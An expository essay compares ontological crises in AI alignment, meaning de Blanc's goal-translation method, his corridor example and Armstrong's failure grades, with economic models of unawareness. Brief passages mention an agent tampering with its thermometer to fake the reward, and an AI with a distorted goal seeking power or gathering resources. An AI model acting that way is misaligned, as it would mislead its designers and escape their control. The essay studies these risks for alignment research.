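# Ontological Crises in AI Alignment and the Economic Theory of Unawareness

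## What an agent's model of the world is and how it can change

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses what to do in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. To choose sensibly, it needs a world model, which describes the states its surroundings might be in and what each of its actions would cause. Artificial intelligence researchers also call this model the agent's ontology, meaning the set of states, objects and relations the agent uses to describe the world. The agent's beliefs, and usually its goals, are stated in these terms.

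An agent's model of the world can change, as when an explorer lands on a continent that no map showed or a better theory replaces the one a program was using. Two groups of researchers have asked what should then happen to the agent's beliefs and goals. One group works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers want. In that field, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described an agent whose goal made sense in its old model and may have no clear meaning in the new one, a situation now known as an ontological crisis. The other group consists of economists and philosophers who study unawareness, the condition of not conceiving of a possibility at all. Both groups build on decision theory, and most of their differences are easier to see once its basic terms are defined.

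### States, acts and outcomes

The best-known version of the theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage separated outcomes, which an agent cares about, from states of the world, which it is uncertain about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), going for a stroll without an umbrella results in a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't, while taking an umbrella results in a comfortable stroll either way.

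A state must be so complete that anyone who knew it would know what every act would lead to. Schipper (2016) points out in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* that states must also be mutually exclusive and cover every case, and that the agent's choice must not affect which state holds. An outcome must include everything that matters to the agent. For someone who enjoys lemonade more on hot days, the outcome must be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade".

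Suppose a clinic uses a program to choose between two drugs, A and B, for patients with a certain disease. The program conceives of two outcomes, "recovers" and "does not recover", in the sense that its model has a term for each. It assumes that every patient ends in one or the other. The chance of recovery is 0.6 under drug A and 0.5 under drug B.

A state must specify what each drug would do for the patient, so two drugs with two possible outcomes each make four states. The bottom row of the table gives one set of probabilities that fits the two recovery chances.

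| | Both drugs work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | recovers | recovers | does not recover | does not recover |
| Drug B | recovers | does not recover | recovers | does not recover |
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The economist Edi Karni argues for constructing states this way. Economists often start from a ready-made list of states, but Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, derives the states from the acts and outcomes, which makes it clear how the list changes when a new act or outcome turns up. With a third outcome, for instance, the clinic's table would need nine columns. Karni accepts the odd consequence that nobody ever observes a complete state. A patient who takes drug A and recovers learns that one of the first two columns is the true one, but never finds out which, because that depends on what the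 other act would have led to.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

The numbers in the bottom row are the program's credences, or degrees of belief. Credences must obey the rules of probability, so none is negative, the credences of all the states add up to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences of the states in which it is true. "Drug A works" is true in the first two columns, so the program's credence in it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and "drug B works" is true in the first and third, so its credence is 0.5.

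One old argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of somebody with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. This person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. They spend $105 and collect $100 whatever happens. Some philosophers object that a sure loss of money is a practical fault, not a fault in the beliefs themselves. They argue instead that for any credences that break the rules, there is a set that obeys them and is closer to the truth whether the claim is true or false.

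Utility measures how much the agent wants each outcome. Ranking outcomes doesn't measure the distances between them. The standard way to do that is with lotteries, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between. If they are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 3/4 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1.

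But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and these numbers describe the same preferences. In general, if *u* is a utility function for an agent, so is *a·u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. An agent's preferences therefore determine its utility function except for the scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, much as temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So a utility of 0 does not mean "worthless" or "indifferent", and one agent's utility of 1 can't be used to compare its satisfaction with another's.

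The clinic's program gives "recovers" utility 1 and "does not recover" utility 0. To compare the drugs it works out the expected utility of each, which is the utility of the outcome in each state, multiplied by the credence in that state and added up:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × *u*(outcome of the act in that state)

For drug A this comes to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and for drug B to 0.5, so the program picks A. On the scale with 5 and 1 the totals would be 3.4 and 3.0, and it would still pick A. When there are only two outcomes, any two numbers lead to the same choice as long as recovery has the higher one. The 1 and the 0 therefore show only that recovery is better. The program has not needed to represent how much better, because that has no meaning until there is a third outcome to compare with.

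Economists attach great importance to a theorem of Savage's that connects all this to behaviour. Savage listed six axioms about an agent's preferences between acts and proved that, if the preferences satisfy them, there is exactly one set of credences, and one utility function up to scale and zero point, for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. An observer can then in principle infer the agent's beliefs and values from its choices. The most important axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which the preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they lead to the same outcome. In the clinic example, the drugs do equally well in the first and last columns, so the decision depends only on the middle two, where A's advantage of 0.2 outweighs B's of 0.1.

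People often violate this principle in experiments, sometimes without seeming unreasonable, and some rival theories do without it. Most work on unawareness still uses the standard theory. In their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson say they use it for simplicity and not out of conviction.

Savage's theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. With two outcomes and four states, there are 2⁴ = 16 such assignments. Schipper, using a table of the same shape, counts only four of the sixteen as coherent. The other twelve include an act that makes a patient recover when neither drug works for them. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the agent's lists of states and outcomes, which it takes as fixed from the start.

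### Learning as the removal of possibilities

Suppose that a patient takes drug A and recovers. The program now knows that the state is not "only B works" and not "neither works". Conditioning, the standard rule for learning, has two steps. The program sets the credence of every excluded state to zero, and then multiplies the remaining ones by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The surviving states had credences 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 0.6, so dividing by 0.6 turns them into 2/3 and 1/3. The program's credence that drug B would also have worked for this patient has gone up from 1/2 to 2/3, which is reasonable if patients who respond to one drug tend to respond to the other. In symbols, the new credence in a claim *H* after learning *E* is

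P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

provided that P(E) was above zero.

Rescaling is justified because the recovery was certain to happen in either of the two surviving states, so it gives no reason to favour one over the other. "Both drugs work" was twice as probable as "only A works" beforehand and should stay twice as probable afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* splits the rule into two parts. Certainty requires that the agent become certain of what it has learned, and Rigidity requires that its credences *conditional on* what it has learned stay the same. Bayesians (those who hold that credences should obey the probability rules and change by conditioning) have extended this conservative idea of keeping whatever the evidence leaves untouched to cases in which the evidence makes a claim more probable without making it certain.

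Conditioning can remove states but never add any. A state with credence zero also stays at zero, because conditioning multiplies the credences of the remaining states by a common factor. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) points out that on the Bayesian picture an agent's universe shrinks as information comes in, whereas in history and ordinary experience people often come to accept things that were once inconceivable.

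### Conceiving of something new

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on uprooting the plants by hand. She considers two states, that the moth would eat the cactus and that it would not, and has credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in them. It has not occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest. Her credences obey the rules of probability and her choice maximizes expected utility, but she may still be making a serious mistake.

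Suppose the thought now occurs to her. She has not learned that either of her two states is true or false, so she has nothing to condition on. The new possibility previously had no credence, not even zero, because it was not on her list. Her credences of 0.9 and 0.1 already add up to 1, so she has none left to give it. The space of possibilities over which she spread her credences has changed, and conditioning does not cover such a change.

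Savage's mathematics allows the list of states to include every logically possible one, in which case nothing new could ever turn up. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theory would then no longer describe how the agent reasons, since nobody can weigh a possibility they have never thought of. This is even clearer for a program, which can reason only with the variables in its model.

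Steele and Stefánsson see the agent's own limited list of states and outcomes as the next step in a long development. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the utilities to the agent and treated the probabilities as given. Savage left the probabilities to the agent as well, but still treated the states and outcomes as given. Letting the agent supply those too is a natural continuation, though it raises a problem that Steele and Stefánsson admit they cannot fully answer. The great attraction of Savage's theory was that choices reveal beliefs and values, and it is hard to see how a choice could reveal someone's attitude to an outcome they have not conceived of without bringing that outcome to their attention.

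### Three changes at the clinic

The clinic's program can run into the same difficulty in several ways. In an expansion, a third outcome appears, because some patients end up in a condition that the program had counted as neither "recovers" nor "does not recover". In a refinement, patients turn out to differ by a gene that the model left out, so each old state splits by whether the patient carries it. In a reconceptualization, a better medical theory replaces the old one, and none of its variables is called "recovery" or corresponds to it exactly.

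In such a case, alignment researchers ask what the program should now pursue. Its designers assigned the number 1 to a term in the old model to specify what they wanted to happen to patients. If the new model lacks that term, the program may predict each drug's effects better than before but have no way to rank the drugs. Better evidence about the drugs will not help, because the program lacks a goal defined in the new model.

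Economists, and the philosophers who work with them, ask instead how the program's new probabilities and choices should relate to its old ones. Before the change, the program considered "only A works" twice as probable as "only B works", and it preferred A. Should that ratio and that preference stay the same after the discovery of the gene? Work in this tradition mostly assumes that the agent can say what it wants once it sees the new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's ends as given and leave the study of them to others.

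## Ontological crises in AI alignment

The clinic's program lost its goal when a better medical theory had no term for "recovery". Peter de Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, illustrated the same problem with an example from physics. In his example, an agent uses classical physics to model the world, and its task is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designers can write the goal as a function of the atoms' movements. If the agent later switches to quantum physics, its new model has no clearly defined atoms and may not mention atoms at all. The goal function still takes atoms as its input, but the new model does not provide them.

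Keeping the model fixed would avoid the problem but would make the agent weak. If the agent instead learns a model before the designers write its goal, they may not understand what it has learned. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with a model its designers understand and a goal defined in terms of that model, and upgrades the model later.

Another way to avoid the problem is to define the goal entirely in terms of percepts, the agent's sensory inputs. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way, since it always tries to maximize the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. An agent that wants a certain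 thermometer reading can get it by heating the room or by tampering with the thermometer, but tampering doesn't help an agent that wants the room itself to be warm.

### Translating the goal

De Blanc keeps the agent's original utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each state of the old model O₀, and translates new states into old ones. Suppose a map φ takes each state of the new model O₁ to the corresponding state of O₀. The agent can then give each new state the utility of its translation, which defines a utility function *U*∘φ ("*U* after φ") on O₁. The map has to run from new to old because a map in the other direction might miss some new states and leave them without a utility. The projections that economists use in models of unawareness run the same way, from richer descriptions to poorer ones.

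A new state may resemble several old ones, so φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility is then an average:

(*U*∘φ)(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × *U*(old state)

The probabilities for each new state add up to 1, so changing the scale or zero point of *U* changes *U*∘φ in the same way and does not affect the agent's preferences.

The difficult part is finding φ. De Blanc sets three requirements. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. The third requirement matters most in practice. The argument for it is that two good models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.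 This is more plausible for two maps of a building than for classical and quantum physics, which give similar predictions for everyday measurements but very different accounts of what the world contains.

To make "nearly isomorphic" precise, de Blanc considers only finite-state models. At each step the agent acts, the world enters one of a finite number of hidden states, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The next state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the current state, in both cases possibly with some randomness. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model:

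- For each action *x* there is a transition matrix *T*ˣ. Each column belongs to one current state and lists the probabilities of the next states.
- A single output matrix *A* lists, for each state, the probabilities of the sensor readings.

The old and new models have different states but the same actions and sensor readings, which belong to the agent's body. The models have nothing else in common, so any comparison between them has to use these actions and readings.

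The comparison also needs a second map, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent translates its current state into old terms with φ, applies the old model's transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The product of these steps, φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's *T*₁ˣ, and φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar readings, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ to *A*₀.

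Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q* it is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

If *p* makes one outcome certain, this reduces to −ln *q* for that outcome. It is zero for a perfect prediction, and infinite if *q* rules out something that actually happens. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns, treating the models' own matrices as the truth and the simulated ones as approximations. The maps φ and φ⁻¹ are the ones that minimize

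Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The paper's formula has an extra φ⁻¹ before *A*₀φ and an extra φ before *A*₁φ⁻¹. These must be mistakes, because they give the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply, and a sensor reading needs no translation. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.

In the 2011 thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one reader asked why the paper used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions swap places. Another thought it was premature to look for algorithms when choosing a model raises so many unsolved philosophical problems.

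### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, so *U* = (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A hill-climbing program, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements, searched for the best maps. It settled on different answers in different runs, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

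| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one. The new middle cell maps about half to old cell 2 and half to old cell 3, because it is two steps from the right end, like old cell 2, and two steps from the left end, like old cell 3. The goal becomes *U*∘φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

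The simulation is far from perfect. Suppose the agent moves right from the new middle cell to new cell 4. In the old model, this becomes a move from cell 2 or cell 3, with about equal probability, to cell 3 or cell 4. Translating the result back gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end a probability of 0.50, so the divergence is −ln 0.36, or about 1.0. De Blanc observes that a state translated into the other model and back nearly returns to itself. This is roughly true of the old cells, which each return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85. The new middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

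The paper doesn't test a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to be in the third cell of four, *U* would have been (0, 0, 1, 0), and the same φ would turn it into (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent would now most want to be in the fourth cell. The third cell of the old corridor was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different cells, and the method gives the highest utility to the one next to the right end. It could not match cells by counting from the left, because old cell 4 would then correspond to new cell 4. The agent sees the right end from old cell 4 but not from new cell 4, so the divergence would be infinite.

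The translation is good if the designers picked the third cell because it was next to the right end, but wrong if they picked it because it was two steps from the left end, where they keep the agent's charger. Nothing in either model could reveal the mistake, because the designers' reason was never part of the old model and φ by design depends only on the models' structure. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis. "Stand at the right end" is an example of that kind.

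The 0.496 also affects what the agent does. The agent has no action for staying put, so it must move at every step unless it is at an end. If utility accrues at each step, an agent that wanted the third of four cells could do no better than spend every other step there, and it didn't matter whether it stepped left or right in between. After the translation, it should shuttle between new cells 4 and 3, for an average of 0.748, and avoid the right end, which would lower the average to 0.5. Nobody decided that the middle cell was about half as good as the fourth. The agent treats 0.496 as a measure of how much its designers value the middle cell, when it actually measures how ambiguous the translation is.

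A reader of the paper raised a related problem in 2013. Suppose a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, with utility equal to the number, and closer inspection shows a hundred positions. If φ assigns each block of ten new positions to one old position, the top ten all get utility 9, so the agent will stop at position 90 when its designers presumably wanted 99. Probabilities that shift gradually along the line would smooth out the steps, but the old goal alone doesn't determine how to shift them. The reader also thought the agent rarely needs to compute φ from scratch, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how the old quantities relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for converting velocities. An agent that found the extra cell by walking past what it had taken for the right end would know which cell was new, but de Blanc's method uses only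 the two finished models.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. It does not cover continuous models, such as the one in the temperature example, agents whose sensors or motors change, or models with time steps of different lengths. A philosophical limit is that the method separates uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state holds within a model. De Blanc suggests that a better approach might use one model, give utilities to some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. Later technical work is called ontology identification. *Ontology identification* uses the standard example of an agent that must still recognize diamonds after its model of physics has changed.

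The temperature and corridor examples both replace a coarse model with a finer one of the same surroundings. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls this a change of granularity and argues that other crises need other remedies. In some, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when an agent moves to a culture where pointing a finger is an insult. In others, what the goal refers to turns out not to exist, as when an agent has to find somebody's sister and learns that the person has none. A translation map helps little in that case, because it can only classify every state the agent might reach as one in which it has not found her.

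### When the translation goes wrong

In October 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked on LessWrong what would happen if methods like these failed. He imagined an AI that wants to maximize pleasure over time and then learns that time is relative. It might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or it might forbid them to move. A fast traveller ages less than the people who stay behind, so fast travel makes a happy life last longer if the AI measures pleasure by its own clock, but shortens the pleasure if the AI counts the time that people themselves experience before some fixed date.

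Armstrong sorted the possible failures into five grades:

- The AI can no longer make sense of the world at all. This would be harmless, but Armstrong considers it very unlikely, because the AI's own observations and reasoning led it to the new model.
- Its utility function becomes so scrambled that nothing it does makes a difference, for instance because utility now depends on microscopic details it can't control. Armstrong rates the danger as low.
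- Its utility function becomes alien, but the AI can still affect it. The danger is very high, though the AI's aims might be strange enough for people to notice.
- It keeps its old values with a lot of noise added. Armstrong calls this the most dangerous case, because the change is hard to notice.
- It keeps its old values with a little noise. The danger is still high, but safety precautions built into the utility function may survive.

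The danger is therefore greatest in the middle of the range. These are one person's judgements, and they assume a powerful AI that would seek power to achieve almost any goal. Commenters on the post disputed that a scrambled AI would do nothing. An AI that saw no way to affect its utility might gather resources in case it was mistaken. Parts of the program, such as its memory manager, might also keep working effectively after the overall goal had stopped guiding them. Designers who want such an AI to shut down have to build that in beforehand.

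### Can an agent with a fixed prior have a crisis?

The first reply to Armstrong's post made the more basic objection that an AI can never abandon its ontology if its designers give it a prior (its credences before any evidence) and a utility function defined on the same states. The AI either becomes more and more confused or, if the prior is rich enough, finds a way to explain its observations in the original terms. In both cases the utility function still applies, though it may no longer correspond to the world in the way its designers intended.

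The objection overlooks cases where the agent observes something to which it assigned probability zero. Suppose the agent in the corridor is certain that there are four cells, but there are actually five. It starts at the left end and moves right three times. Its model gives "right end" a probability of 1, but it observes "neither end". Conditioning on that observation means dividing by zero, so the agent's credences are undefined, and so are the expected utilities that depend on them.

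Now suppose the model allows each move to fail 1% of the time. After three moves, the agent still doesn't see the right end. Under its model, this had about a 2% chance of happening once the first move had succeeded, so the agent concludes that a move failed. The same thing happens on every crossing. Ten such crossings in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷, but the agent would still blame failed moves, because its prior contains no other explanation. The agent is confused, as the objection predicts, and its goal still applies. But if the goal is "third cell", it applies to two different places. Two moves from the left end, the agent is 99% sure that it is in the third cell, and it is in the third of the five cells. One move from the right end, it is certain that it is in the third cell, but it is in the fourth.

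A richer prior fixes the agent's beliefs. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.01 that there are five cells, its credence rises to about a third after one crossing and to more than 95% after two. This is ordinary conditioning and involves no crisis. But for the agent to act, its utility function must already cover the states of the five-cell corridor, so somebody has to translate the goal before the agent starts running. De Blanc expected designers to work this way. They would give the agent credences over many models and a utility function written for one of them, and a program would translate that function to the others before anyone turned the agent on.

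The third possibility is that an agent interprets everything in its original terms. An agent that can conceive only of classical particles might explain quantum experiments by supposing that a huge classical machine computes the results and feeds them to the agent's sensors. The agent's temperature goal would still be well defined, but it would concern the movements of particles that don't exist.

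The objection is therefore right about the agent it describes, which never replaces its model. But the translation problem remains unsolved unless the designers translate the agent's goal in advance. They can do so only for models that they or their program can list, so the objection is weaker for an agent that comes up with a theory nobody anticipated.

### Ontological crises in humans

De Blanc suggested studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) took up the question on LessWrong, starting with the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics. A prankster "upgrades" this model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes objects such as coins and sofas as inputs,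 so when it receives particles instead, it produces an error that crashes the robot.

Wei Dai argues that human goals also depend on a model of the world that physics doesn't support. People divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and treat each as a basic kind of thing. In this model, a person's pain is like a label on the person, and selfishness is simple because it only means treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. An AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

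Yet learning physics doesn't crash people. Wei Dai thinks this is because they never really switch models. They keep the old model and the old values, and add rules of thumb for consulting physics in particular situations. This lets them use physics without deciding which patterns of particles constitute pain. The fixed-prior objection describes something close to this in an AI. Wei Dai doubts that the human approach will keep working if people one day exist in many copies or merge into group minds, because the old model has no place for such beings.

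A reader replied that human preferences already refer to the real world, because the world determines a person's mental map and the map determines the person's value judgements. Composing these steps gives a function from the world to value, *U*∘φ, with the human brain as φ. The difficulty, raised in the replies, is that this function must cover every possible state of the world, including those that no human brain has ever had to represent.

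It is not clear which human experiences count as ontological crises. The LessWrong reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example, and Pärnpuu uses it too. Wei Dai disagrees, because a world without gods is a special case of the old model, with the number of gods set to zero. Every new state is then already an old state, so the translation map φ is not needed. That seems right, but a goal can be well defined and still give no guidance. If someone cared only about doing what God wants, every state without a God would have the same utility. Most believers presumably care about other things as well. Pärnpuu's example is a Christian who loses her faith, still wants to help the poor, and finds new reasons for it.

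Wei Dai also asks whether anyone has come through an ontological crisis successfully. One reader offered free will as a test. When people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, some redefine free will to be compatible with physics, and some conclude that they never had it. There is no agreed standard for judging which of these responses is a success.

Wei Dai takes seriously the possibility that there is no solution. Evolution put the human model of the world together piecemeal, and any translation of the values in that model into physics may be arbitrary. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, and for them nihilism might then be a reasonable response. Another reader thought there were more likely to be too many solutions than none. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects coins in the house it was built for, many goals stated in terms of particles would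 satisfy it, and they would lead to different behavior anywhere else.

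## What it means to be unaware of a possibility

The corridor agent expected four cells. It might have considered a fifth cell and ruled it out, or it might have had no notion of a fifth cell. It would have set off down the corridor in the same way in either case, but economists use the word unawareness only for the second. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

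An uncertain agent can list the possibilities but does not know which one holds. Schipper builds on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, the agent conceives of every relevant possibility and can assign each a probability. Under ambiguity, it conceives of them all but struggles to assign probabilities, so its credences are vague. Under unawareness, it does not conceive of them all, so it cannot have even a vague credence in a possibility that its model lacks.

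Someone with even a vague idea of something is not unaware of it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have become ignorant about it instead of unaware of it, because she would have known that she didn't know.

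Being unaware of a claim is different from giving it probability zero. An agent that gives a claim credence 0 gives its negation credence 1, and Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that such an agent would willingly bet its entire wealth on the negation. The clinic's program has no variable for the gene in its model, so it has no credence in either "this patient carries the gene" or "this patient does not carry the gene". Unawareness is symmetric because an agent that cannot conceive of a claim cannot conceive of its negation either.

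### Defining unawareness through knowledge

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern gave the first formal account of awareness in 1988. They wanted to describe people and machines that miss some consequences of what they know. In 1994 the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed a definition of awareness that uses only knowledge.

In the standard economic model of knowledge, a claim corresponds to an event, the set of states in which the claim is true. In each state the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows an event if the event contains all of those states. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows *E*, and ¬*E* is the set of states outside *E*. Modica and Rustichini counted an agent as aware of *E* if it knows *E* or knows that it does not know *E*, and as unaware of *E* otherwise.

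Most economic models cannot represent an agent who is unaware of a possibility, because they assume that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. Economists call this assumption negative introspection. Dropping it to allow for unawareness causes problems, which Dekel and colleagues illustrate with a story about Sherlock Holmes. A human intruder would make the dog bark, a canine intruder would make the cat howl, and if nobody came, both animals would stay quiet. Holmes infers from the silence that nobody came. Watson misses the inference, so on a quiet night he still considers all three states possible.

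On such a night, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because he considers the state with the barking dog possible, and in that state he would know it. He therefore seems to be unaware of the human intruder. But the same calculation shows that he is never unaware of his own unawareness. He would have no notion of a human intruder and yet have a notion of "my being unaware of a human intruder", which makes no sense.

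### Why one set of states is not enough

Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem goes far beyond Watson. They write *U*(*E*) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of *E*. (In this section *U* stands for unawareness, not utility.) They do not define *U* in terms of knowledge, but only require it to meet three conditions:

- Plausibility: *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*). An agent that is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that it does not know *E*.
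- KU introspection: *KU*(*E*) = ∅. The agent never knows that it is unaware of *E* in particular.
- AU introspection: *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*). An agent that is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*.

The proof also uses an assumption called necessitation. If *S* is the set of all states, necessitation requires that *K*(*S*) = *S*. A tautology such as "it is raining or it is not raining" is true in every state, so this means that the agent always knows tautologies. The theorem then follows in one line:

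*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(*S*) = ∅

AU introspection gives *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)), and plausibility, applied to the event *U*(*E*), gives *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))). By KU introspection the agent never knows *U*(*E*), so ¬*K*(*U*(*E*)) equals *S*. By necessitation the agent knows *S* in every state, so ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) is empty. *U*(*E*) is therefore empty for every event *E*, which means the agent is never unaware of anything.

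Necessitation may seem too demanding for an agent with a limited mind, but weakening it doesn't help much. A weaker version only requires the agent to know the trivial tautologies about claims it is aware of, such as "if it is raining, it is raining". Dekel and colleagues prove that under this version, an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The standard model identifies a claim with the set of states in which it is true. "The patient recovers or does not recover" and "the patient carries the gene or does not carry it" are both true in every state, so the model treats them as one claim. If the clinic's program knows the first, it must also know the second, even though it has no notion of the gene. Dekel and colleagues call this identification of claims with sets of states "event sufficiency". They also describe a second assumption, "real states",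 under which every claim is either true or false in every state. They suggest giving up real states, because the states in a standard model are both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be, and an agent that is unaware of something should have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

Some researchers dispute that the theorem rules out standard models. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a truly unaware agent violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the model. That is a fair reply to the one-line proof, but the version with the weaker assumption still stands, so a standard model of unawareness must also violate that assumption or one of the three conditions. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three notions of awareness and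 argue that standard models may fail for one but can represent the other two. The theorem's force therefore depends on the notion of awareness. When an agent's model of the world changes, the relevant notion is lack of conception, for which the three conditions are hard to give up.

### Several state spaces, from rich to poor

In Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model, the agent's states can describe less than the analyst's, but the model covers only one agent. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; published 2006) does the same for several agents who reason about one another. It replaces the single set of states with many sets, called spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. A projection maps each state of a richer space to one state of a poorer space by erasing whatever the poorer space cannot describe.

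Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, works through an example with two propositions. A firm is worth $100 a share. A lawsuit would lower the value by $20, and an innovation would raise it by $20. The firm's owner is aware of the possible lawsuit but not of the innovation, and a potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. There are four spaces:

| Space | Its states | States the owner considers possible when in this space |
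|---|---|---|
| Both | innovation and lawsuit; innovation only; lawsuit only; neither | lawsuit; no lawsuit |
| Lawsuit | lawsuit; no lawsuit | lawsuit; no lawsuit |
| Innovation | innovation; no innovation | the blank state |
| Empty | one blank state | the blank state |

The state "innovation and lawsuit" projects to "lawsuit" in the lawsuit space, to "innovation" in the innovation space, and to the blank state in the empty space. Whichever of the four full states is true, the owner considers "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" possible. He is therefore uncertain about the lawsuit, and he is unaware of the innovation because neither state refers to it.

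An event now includes states from several spaces. "There is an innovation" is true in three of the nine states, namely the two full states with an innovation and the state "innovation" in the innovation space. Its negation is also true in three. The claim is neither true nor false in the other three, which are "lawsuit", "no lawsuit" and the blank state. The negation of an event is therefore no longer the set of all other states, and the real-states assumption fails.

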